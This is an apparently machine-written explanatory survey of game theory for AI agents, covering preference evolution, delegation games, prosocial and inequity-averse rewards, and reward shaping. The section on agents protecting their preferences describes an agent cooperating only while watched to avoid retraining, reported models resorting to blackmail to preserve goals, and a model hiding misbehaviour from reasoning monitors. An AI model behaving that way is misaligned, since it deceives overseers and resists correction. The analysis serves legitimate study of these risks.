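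In the Prisoner's Dilemma, entrants that are averse to exploiting others can gain an advantage if agents can see each other's preferences, but not if preferences are hidden. Suppose the usual matrix gives the material payoffs and the existing agents are all self-interested, so they defect and get 1 each. The entrants value lone defection at 2 instead of 4. If preferences are visible, the entrants can defect against self-interested agents and cooperate with each other. If they do, an entrant that meets another entrant with probability ε averages 1 + 2ε, while the self-interested agents still get 1. If preferences are hidden, a rare entrant that cooperates gets 0 in almost every game. It does better by defecting, but then it has no advantage over the self-interested agents.

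Once everyone is averse to exploiting and cooperates, they defect against a visibly self-interested entrant, which earns 1 while the others earn 3 from cooperating with each other. But an agent that cooperates with anyone also earns 3, so selection doesn't stop such agents from multiplying by chance. If they exceed two thirds of the population, a self-interested entrant earns more than 3 on average and can spread.

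Dekel and colleagues also studied partial observability. Their conclusions about pure-strategy outcomes mostly hold when players almost always or almost never see each other's preferences, except that an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable if there is any chance of observation.

Mutual defection is such an equilibrium. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of seeing its opponent's preferences, and the entrants value mutual cooperation at 200. When an entrant sees another entrant, there is a 1% chance that the other has seen it too. Cooperating is then worth 0.01 · 200 = 2 to the entrant and defecting about 1.03, so it cooperates. Each act of cooperation lowers the agent's own material payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so entrants gain an average of 0.02 whenever they meet, while the self-interested agents gain nothing.

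In this example, observation is rare but always accurate. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signals are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable no matter how often players receive them. An entrant that relied on such signals would mostly cooperate with defectors. Occasional reliable inspections of an AI agent could therefore matter more than constant vague clues about it.

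When agents can see each other's preferences, selection can also favour those that always fight. Suppose two agents each fight or yield. If both fight, each gets −1; if both yield, each gets 2; and if only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Against each other, self-interested agents fight two thirds of the time and average 2/3. They yield to an agent they know will always fight, so it gets 4 against each of them. Alger and Weibull recount a model by Banerjee and Weibull (1995) with only three possible types: self-interested agents, constant fighters and constant yielders. In this game, the stable mix has 10 fighters for every 3 self-interested agents, and both types average only 2/13, or about 0.15. The low payoff is possible because the model leaves out other types, such as agents that yield only to their own kind.

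### Homo moralis and assortative matching

Cooperation can also spread while preferences stay hidden, provided that like tends to meet like. Alger and Weibull found that selection then favours an unusual utility function. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff from playing x against y. An agent they call *Homo moralis* has the utility function

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is its degree of morality. The π(x, x) term is what the agent would earn if its opponent did the same as it does. At κ = 0 the agent is self-interested, and at κ = 1 it picks whatever would be best if everyone did it. The opponent's payoff appears nowhere in the formula, so this is different from altruism.

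In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's utilities are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 3κ |
| **Agent defects** | 4 − 3κ | 1 |

Whichever action the other agent takes, cooperating gives the agent a payoff 3κ − 1 higher than defecting. Defection is therefore dominant when κ is below 1/3, and cooperation is dominant when κ is above 1/3. At κ = 1/3, the agent is indifferent.

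The value of κ that selection favours depends on who meets whom. Let σ, the index of assortativity, be the probability that a very rare entrant meets another entrant. It is zero under random matching, and 1/2 if siblings inherit a dominant genetic trait and interact with each other. Alger and Weibull prove that when preferences are hidden, *Homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against every preference that leads to different behaviour.

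A direct comparison gives the same threshold. Rare cooperators among defectors earn 3 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3σ. Defectors earn 1, so cooperators do better when σ is above 1/3.

### What counts as fitness for an AI model

Applying this theory to AI models requires a counterpart to material payoff. The training score is one candidate, since training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. But the developer defines the score and can change it, and a training run often adjusts a single network instead of selecting among many. Market share is closer to material payoff in the original theory, because principals keep the agents that serve them well and drop the others.

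In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market in which survival depended on earnings. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not adapt deliberately.

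Selection by market share can favour traits that no principal wanted and no rule rewarded. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. A second market charged agents for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. Output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nothing in that market penalised accuracy, but agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. In a control condition that removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording the prompts probably did not cause the fall in accuracy in the second market.

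The analogy with evolution is weak in other respects. The standard results assume that entrants are rare, but a developer can replace every copy of a model overnight. The developer can also design the replacement to exploit the models already in use, so new preferences need not arise by chance.

A large market share does not by itself make matching assortative. Under random matching, a cooperative model with 40% of the market meets itself in 40% of its games, but defecting models also meet it in 40% of theirs. The cooperative model earns 0.4 · 3 = 1.2 per game, while the defecting models earn 0.4 · 4 + 0.6 · 1 = 2.2. Matching would be assortative if, for example, a platform paired agents from the same developer.

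Selection can act on a whole family of copies at once, which changes what succeeds. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that each choose between completing a task and respecting a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. The copies that took it reproduce and the rest disappear.

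Suppose the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and respecting the rule in the other 20%. A copy that always does the task has the best chance of reproducing. But if every copy does so, the family dies out the first time the environment rewards respecting the rule, which takes five generations on average. In the long run, the family grows fastest if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% respect the rule, even though a copy that chooses at random in these proportions succeeds only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An analyst who watched a single copy would probably mistake its choices to respect the rule for errors.

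This result depends on the copies sharing the risk. If each copy faced an independent draw, always doing the task would be best. If all copies face the same draw in half of the generations, the best share is about 88%. The model therefore fits a developer that withdraws a whole model family after a failure better than it fits customers who each drop a single agent.

The behaviour that the environment rewards can also change. A test environment that scores only task completion favours copies that always do the task. Brennan and colleagues find that when an agent keeps count of all its past experience, it loses its respect for the rule more slowly if it saw more human judgments beforehand. An agent with limited memory loses that respect more easily.

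### Fast play inside slow change

Indirect evolution assumes that play adjusts faster than preferences. Agents settle into an equilibrium while their preferences are effectively fixed, and the results of that equilibrium then slowly change their preferences. The same two-stage analysis can apply to principals who retrain their agents after seeing how the agents performed.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives conditions under which the slow process has a predictable end. It defines a "types game", in which each player picks a preference and receives the material payoff from the resulting equilibrium. Suppose that each pair of preferences leads to exactly one equilibrium, that repeatedly eliminating dominated choices in the types game leaves a single preference, and that preferences that earn more grow faster. The population then converges on that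 preference from any starting mix that includes every possible preference. In a smooth types game, elimination leaves a single preference if each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own preference and its best choice of preference moves by less than one unit when the other player's moves by one.

The Cournot firms that report false costs to their agents meet this condition, since firm 1's best report is (2 − x₂)/4 when firm 2 reports x₂. Suppose both firms first report the true cost of 0.5, then repeatedly retrain their agents, each using the best report against the other's last one. Both report 0.375, then about 0.406, then about 0.398, and approach the equilibrium of 0.4.

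The principals who bargain over 10 units do not meet this condition, because the best reply, d₁ = 10 − d₂, changes by a full unit for each unit change in d₂. If both agents hold out for 4, each principal retrains its agent to hold out for 6. The agents then cannot agree and the principals get nothing, so both go back to 4. If the principals always retrain at the same time, they repeat this cycle forever.

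An equilibrium computed with the agents' current preferences is a good prediction only if play settles before the preferences change much. The exponential weights agent from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example eventually learns to defect, but after 100 rounds its odds of defecting are only about 1.3 to 1. If its developer retrains it every 100 rounds and each retraining restarts its learning, it will keep cooperating almost half the time, even though the equilibrium is to defect in every round.

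A gradual change in preferences can cause a sudden change in play. Suppose two agents value mutual cooperation at 3 and lone defection at 2, and both cooperate. Repeated retraining then gradually raises the value of lone defection. Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium until that value passes 3, when defection becomes dominant and both agents switch. If the developers bring the value back down to 2, the agents may continue to defect, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium at that value. To predict play, an analyst therefore needs to know the history as well as the current preferences.

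Slow change can also remove the conditions that made a fast equilibrium possible. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. Before they play, each person sees which agent the other has chosen. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Selection acts on these people, who are the agents' principals.

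Suppose the extra satisfaction is worth 2 and 30% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI agents, nobody can tell the two types apart, so everyone defects and earns 1. With AI agents, there is an equilibrium in which about 42% of the conditional cooperators choose the agent that can only cooperate. The other conditional cooperators see this commitment and cooperate too, but selfish people exploit it. The average material payoff is 1.375 for selfish people and about 1.10 for conditional cooperators.

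Both groups are better off than before, but selfishness now spreads. Once the share of conditional cooperators has fallen to 20%, the commitment is no longer worthwhile, so nobody chooses the constrained agent. Everyone earns 1 again, and there are fewer conditional cooperators than at the start.

Ao and Wu find that this need not happen if people can refuse to deal with the owners of unconstrained agents. In one equilibrium, everybody chooses the constrained agent and both groups earn the same, although selfish people still do better in other equilibria. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues more broadly that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it accounts for how preferences affect who meets whom. AI agents that can screen each other before a deal may have more control than people do over whom they meet.

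### Agents that change the preferences they serve

An agent's behaviour can change what its principal wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about health, because that is easier than getting her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, in a way she would originally have found horrifying.

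Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ to the usual decision process. It represents a person's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else about them that affects how they judge outcomes. The agent's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function. If no policy is best under every reward function that can arise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

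In the simplest example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's original preferences rate the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will always expose him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Over ten steps, the total is −100 + 900 = 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because they count each click when it happens.

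Using the person's initial preferences throughout removes the reward for making the person easier to please, but it can also lock those preferences in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep supplying him with conspiracy theories to prevent him from changing. A therapy chatbot that learned what a user wanted at the outset could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that they would otherwise have come to question.

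An analyst can formally restore fixed preferences by including θ in the state. This may be enough to predict what a system trained on a particular objective will do, but it doesn't determine which of Bob's preferences that objective should have included.

### Agents that protect or choose their own preferences

Retraining depends on the agent accepting it. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, models when an agent has reason to do so. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether it may act. It wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is.

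Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is harmful, waiting for the human to decide is worth 6, because the human stops the action only when it is harmful. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if e is below 0.4. But an agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human ever makes a mistake.

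An agent whose preferences differ from its principal's may have a reason to prevent correction. Suppose a self-interested agent will play the Prisoner's Dilemma every round against partners that always cooperate. Its developer watches only the first round, and will retrain it to cooperate forever if it defects. By the agent's current preferences, defecting in the first round earns 4 and then 3 in each later round. Cooperating earns 3 and then 4 in each later round, because the agent can then defect unobserved. Cooperating first loses 1 now and gains δ/(1 − δ) later, so the agent will do it if its discount factor δ is above 1/2. An observer who fitted a utility function to the first round would conclude that the agent is averse to exploiting its partners.

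There is some evidence of similar behaviour in language models. Brennan and colleagues cite experiments Anthropic published in 2025, in which models in simulated deployments resorted to blackmail when something threatened their goals or their continued operation. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Such hiding does not require a wish to preserve a goal, since the penalty applied only to what the developers could see.

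A self-interested agent can sometimes do better by accepting retraining than by resisting it. Suppose it expects to meet a partner that is averse to exploiting cooperators and can see its preferences. With its current preferences, both will defect and it will earn 1. If it lets its developer make it averse to exploiting too, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, worth 3 to it by its current preferences. If the partner cannot see the change, the agent gives up the option of exploiting a cooperator and gets nothing in return. An agent that can choose its own future preferences faces the same choice as a principal in the preference-selection game.

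### Which preferences should judge the outcome

The principals' payoffs can still serve as the measure of a good outcome as long as only the agents' preferences change. That measure becomes uncertain when the principals' preferences change too. The same problem arises in economics, where Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other institutions shape people's preferences as well as allocate goods. If they do, judging institutions by the preferences they produce may favour whichever one makes people easiest to please.

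One response is to give weight to both earlier and later preferences. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues (2021) model people who choose their own outlook and judge the future partly by their present outlook and partly by the one they expect to have. Suppose Bob rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 by his present outlook and 100 by his later one, and rates doing nothing at 0 by both. If he gives his present outlook a weight of w and his later one a weight of 1 − w, each exposure is worth −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w to him, so he would accept the change if w is below 1/2. The model describes how a person might decide, but this doesn't imply that an AI system should use the same weight on that person's behalf, especially if the system can also influence the weight.

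Another response is to allow influence only when it is good according to all of the preferences involved. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including one of this cautious kind, and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was so risk-averse that in many settings the agent could only do nothing. They also show that retelling Bob's example with a different story but the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so formal structure alone may not determine whether influence is acceptable. They hope that AI systems can still find acceptable compromises, as people often do when they help a friend whose wishes are changing.

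Some judgments about a game's outcomes are the same whether the analyst uses the players' earlier or later preferences. Suppose two principals begin with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and later come to value the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation is efficient and mutual defection is inefficient under both sets of preferences. But the outcome in which Row exploits Column is efficient only under the earlier preferences, because under the later ones both principals value it at 4 and mutual cooperation at 6.

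## Why loyal agents can fail their principals, and rewards that count others' payoffs

Two principals may agree that mutual cooperation is efficient and still not get it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents whose preferences exactly match their principals' will both defect. This is arguably the principals' fault, since each would like to exploit the other. Loyal agents can also fail when everyone involved wants almost the same thing.

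### The Traveler's Dilemma

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. An agent's utility is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality, or plus 2 if both chose the same. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. For the three highest qualities, the payoffs are:

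| | Column chooses 7 | Column chooses 6 | Column chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses 7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 |
| **Row chooses 6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| **Row chooses 5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

If both choose 7, each gets 9, but 7 is never a best response. If the other agent might choose 6 or 7, then 6 is better than 7, because it earns 10 instead of 9 against 7, 8 instead of 6 against 6, and the same against anything lower. If the other agent will certainly choose 5 or less, matching the highest quality it might choose is better than choosing 7. Matching earns 2 more if the other agent chooses that quality, and never earns less.

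So neither agent chooses 7. Once both know this, 6 is the highest quality left, and the same argument rules it out. The elimination continues down to 0, where each agent gets 2 and the service is as bad as possible. The argument also works with a bonus of 4 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so it doesn't depend on the bonus being large relative to the scale.

Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms, including no-regret learning, to end up at quality 0. As with the toll roads, having no regret does not quite guarantee this. Suppose the two agents always choose the same quality as each other and use all eight qualities equally often. Each then earns 5.5 on average, while the best fixed quality would have earned 4.5, so neither has any regret even though the average quality is 3.5. Learning rules that stop using dominated actions, such as exponential weights, cannot sustain this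 pattern.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the ways in which agents can let their principals down. A delegation game has two payoff tables for the same set of moves, one for the agents and one for the principals. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The cars' payoffs are:

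| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose for now that the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars. The autobahn is dominant, so both cars take it and the mean payoff is 3. If they took different roads, the mean would be 4, the highest achievable. The ideal would be 6, but each car would need the autobahn to itself. The cars' failure to cooperate explains the gap between 3 and 4, while the gap between 4 and 6 comes from their conflicting interests and can't be closed by any amount of skill.

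Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's utilities with its principal's after putting both on a common scale. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is the share of what an agent could gain by responding well to the others that it actually gains. An agent that always plays a best response scores 1.
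- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' utilities are to the welfare of the group. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best achievable outcome, after allowing for individual mistakes.

In the cars' game, a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees a mean payoff of at least 3.5 if each car plays its best responses.

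These measures are independent, meaning a game can combine any value of one with any values of the others. The full example also has an individual alignment problem, because the first passenger prefers the beachfront. When both cars take the autobahn, the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car took the beachfront instead, they would get 4 and 6. On a simple version of the measure, the first car's alignment with its passenger is only 1/3, while the second car's is 5/6.

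### A bound on the principals' loss

Call the principals' loss the difference between their best achievable mean payoff and the one they get. With n principals, Sourbut and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The sum accounts for individual misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how the measure calculates distance. A badly aligned agent therefore adds more to the sum if its principal has stronger preferences.

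The square brackets contain the losses in the agents' own game. w₀ is the agents' mean payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest mean they could get if each makes mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. The difference between them is zero if all the agents play best responses. CC is collective capability and w* is the agents' best achievable mean, so the last term in the brackets is the loss from failing to cooperate. r converts the agents' utilities into principals' payoffs. R corrects for differences between the principals' conversion rates, and disappears if the rates are equal.

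If the cars are loyal and play best responses, the only remaining term in the bound is (1 − CC) · (4 − 3). With no collective capability (CC = 0), the bound is 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose. A separate bound on the gap between the ideal and the best achievable outcome depends on collective alignment. The cars' collective alignment is 1/3, which makes this bound 2, exactly the gap between 6 and 4.

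Principals with perfect control over their agents can still lose almost all of the possible welfare. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma in which the agents are loyal and individually capable. As the number of quality levels grows, collective alignment and the share of possible welfare lost both approach 1. In another of their games, the only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but agents that fall slightly short of best responses can end up close to the worst outcome.

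Even agents with perfect individual alignment and capabilities may not maximise their principals' total utility. Suppose one outcome gives the two principals 3 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. If the second agent's utilities are double its principal's, its preferences still match its principal's, but the agents compare totals of 3 and 4 and choose the second outcome. Perfect scores guarantee only that the outcome is Pareto efficient for the principals.

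To test the bounds, the researchers generated random games with about ten outcomes, varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. Principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The bounds were looser in larger games. The tests considered only strategies without randomisation, and random games rarely lead players to outcomes as bad as those in the Traveler's Dilemma. In other simulations, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because estimating capability requires comparing what agents achieved with outcomes they may never produce.

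### Adding the other player's payoff

Developers who want more cooperation can change the training reward so that each agent also cares about the others. The simplest version gives an agent its own payoff plus α times its opponent's. Assume again that training works as intended. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's utilities become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 + 3α | 4α |
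| **Row defects** | 4 | 1 + α |

Cooperating lowers Row's own payoff by 1 and raises Column's by 3, whatever Column does. It therefore changes Row's reward by 3α − 1, so cooperation is dominant when α is above 1/3. The threshold is the same for *Homo moralis* in this game.

The threshold depends on the units in which payoffs are reported. If Column's principal reports payoffs twice as large, Row's agent will cooperate whenever α is above 1/6. An agent with α = 0.2 would then switch from defecting to cooperating, and Column's principal could get 4 by having its own agent defect. A principal can therefore gain by exaggerating its stakes whenever other agents take reported payoffs into account.

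Honest reports do not prevent exploitation either. An agent with α = 1/2 cooperates with every opponent, so its principal gets 0 when the opponent has α = 0. If principals choose α for their own agents, a value below 1/3 is the better choice against any opponent, so the choice of α recreates the original Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer that trains all the agents in a game can ignore this problem.

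In the Traveler's Dilemma, counting the other's payoff helps less. Starting from two choices of 7, an agent that drops to 6 gains 1 and reduces the other agent's payoff by 3, so it will stay at 7 if α is at least 1/3. But two choices of 0 also remain an equilibrium if α is at most 1, because an agent that raises its quality alone loses 2 and the other agent gains 2, while the service stays at 0. When α is between 1/3 and 1, every pair of equal qualities is an equilibrium, whereas the original game had only the bad one, so the agents now face a problem of equilibrium selection.

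### Stag Hunts

A game with a good equilibrium that is risky to aim for and a safe but worse one is called a Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes one when lone defection is worth 2 instead of 4. Suppose the principals' payoffs have this form, and Row believes that Column will cooperate with probability p. A self-interested Row cooperates if p is at least 1/2. If Row adds α times Column's payoff, it cooperates when

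p ≥ (1 − α) / (2(1 + α))

With α = 1/3, Row is willing to cooperate if Column cooperates with a probability of at least 1/4. With α = 1, Row is willing to cooperate even if Column is certain to defect. Training usually starts from roughly random behaviour, so a lower threshold means that more starting points lead to mutual cooperation.

In a Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent can be enough to get both agents to cooperate. If Row reliably cooperates, a self-interested Column does best by cooperating too, which earns it 3 instead of 2. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer argued in 2017 that prosocial learners solve generalised Stag Hunts better than selfish ones, and that a principal can benefit from making only its own agent prosocial. The argument depends on the partner preferring to cooperate with a cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner prefers to defect, and the prosocial agent's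 principal gets nothing.

### Aversion to unequal payoffs

A reward can also penalise differences between payoffs. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapts a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt devised for people. With two players, an agent's utility is its own payoff, minus e for each point it is behind the other player and g for each point it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues informally liken the two penalties to envy and guilt.

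In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator is 4 points ahead, so its utility is 4 − 4g. When g is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 from cooperating. But if the opponent defects, cooperating is worth −4e and defecting 1. An inequity-averse agent therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, unlike one with a high α. With g = 1/2 and e = 0, it cooperates if the probability that its opponent will cooperate is at least 1/2. Raising e to 1 increases that threshold to 5/6, which makes the agent harder to exploit but slower to start cooperating.

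Players in a Markov game collect rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards step by step isn't very meaningful. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards count for less. They trained groups of five agents in two games where each apple is worth 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. In both games, agents can also fine each other, which takes away 1 from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the target.

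Ordinary learners failed in both games. Aversion to being ahead worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, but it helped only a little in Harvest. Aversion to being behind did not improve cooperation in Cleanup. In Harvest, it worked even when only one agent had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much.

Part of the benefit came from timing. The damage from overharvesting appears late, but the penalty for being ahead comes as soon as an agent takes more than its share. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the improvement disappeared. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid an immediate penalty without learning what overharvesting does to the group.

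Both penalties have serious drawbacks. In Harvest, the fines used up a huge amount of the reward that cooperation produced. In Cleanup, nearly all the agents had to be averse to earning more than others, and Hughes and colleagues describe such agents as quite easy to exploit. The method also lets every agent see the others' rewards, which competing principals have little reason to reveal.

A reward can penalise conduct as well as unequal results. Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues have trained language models with moral rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A penalty of 2 for exploiting a cooperator lowers the payoff for defecting alone from 4 to 2 and produces the Stag Hunt above. A model rewarded with the sum of both payoffs (α = 1) would cooperate with anyone. Some "moral" rewards can therefore leave an agent much more exploitable than others. Researchers also have to rename the moves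 and change the game to find out whether a language model has learned a preference about outcomes or only a habit of choosing a particular word.

### Target shares and mixed populations

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how someone wants to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. If an agent earns r and the others earn r̄ on average, the observed angle is arctan(r̄/r). An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° is an equal split, and 90° means that the others get everything. The agent's utility is

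r − w · |target angle − observed angle|

where w sets how much the target matters.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The table gives each group's average total return and an equality score, where 1 means that everyone earned the same:

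| Targets | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists had high total returns, but a small minority of agents received most of them. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but someone had to eat them, and a few agents specialised in doing so. Total returns don't show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. Mixed populations had higher medians than uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup.

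They attribute the mixed populations' success to diversity, but their design makes that hard to establish. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no uniform population was tested at that angle, only at 0°, 45° and 90°. At 45°, the only mean that both kinds shared, mixing made little difference. The success at 75° may largely come from agents giving a lot of weight to others' payoffs while still giving some to their own.

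Pure altruism can backfire in the two-car example. If each car cares only about the other's payoff, each wants to take whichever road the other does not. The game then has two good equilibria, in which the cars take different roads, and a third in which each car takes the autobahn with probability 0.4. In the third, the cars often end up on the same road, and their mean payoff is 2.4, less than the 3 that self-interested cars get. If each car instead values both payoffs equally, the corresponding equilibrium has a mean payoff of 3.2.

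### Estimating payoffs that agents cannot see

Most of these rewards assume that an agent knows what the others earn. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses that model to estimate other agents' rewards from what it sees them do. An agent that has earned 10 for reaching an open door will estimate that another agent at the door has also earned 10.

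That example comes from Escape Room, where each agent can go to a lever or a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and if at least half the agents pull it together, every agent at the door gets 10. With five agents, the best total is 17, when three pull the lever and two go to the door. Self-interested learners earn 0. Nobody pulling the lever is an equilibrium whatever weight the agents give to each other's payoffs, because one agent pulling alone achieves nothing. Some of the agents that estimated each other's rewards nevertheless reached 17, as did agents that could see the true rewards.

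In Clean Up, a five-agent version of Cleanup, agents that saw the true rewards and valued the others' average reward collected the most apples, 1,530. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that worked from estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also estimated future rewards, so an agent that had just cleaned the river looked better off to them than it would have from its past earnings alone.

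Accurate information sometimes did harm. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their total reward was −1,935. Hughes and colleagues had found that aversion to being behind improved overall results in Harvest, so its success seems to depend on the details of the game and the penalties. In the seven-agent version, agents that valued others' rewards and could see them produced more than any that relied on estimates, but one agent got almost all the extra apples.

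Estimating rewards in this way works best if everyone values the same things. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, those two ate about as many apples as the rest. Agents that saw the true rewards did not leave more apples for those two either. The inequity-averse learners that looked ahead also failed when each agent could see only part of the map. In a market with different principals, an agent would have even less information, because a rival's training reward may not match the payoff of the rival's principal.

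*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism and fairness in one reward to address the unequal results of pure benevolence. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the method applies this combined preference to expected future returns but still needs access to the other agents' rewards.

### Bonuses that leave equilibria unchanged

Developers often add bonuses to speed up training, and these can change an agent's preferences by accident. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

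δ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the potential added at each step cancels with the potential subtracted at the next. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, if the potential is bounded or, in a finite game, zero at the end. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount whatever the other agents do, so best responses and Nash equilibria stay the same.

A discount factor of δ = 0.3 is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in this repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer gives the state "nobody has defected yet" a potential of 10 and the state "somebody has" a potential of 0. An agent that always cooperates with a cooperator gets an extra 0.3 × 10 − 10 = −7 in each round, for a discounted total of −7/0.7 = −10. An agent that defects at once gets an extra −10 in the first round and nothing later. The totals are equal, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice.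 By contrast, a plain bonus of 0.1 for every round that ends with no defection so far would be just enough to make grim trigger an equilibrium.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot resolve a social dilemma that has no cooperative equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, shaping can still affect which one the agents reach, because it changes the rewards they receive during training.

### Transfers and contracts

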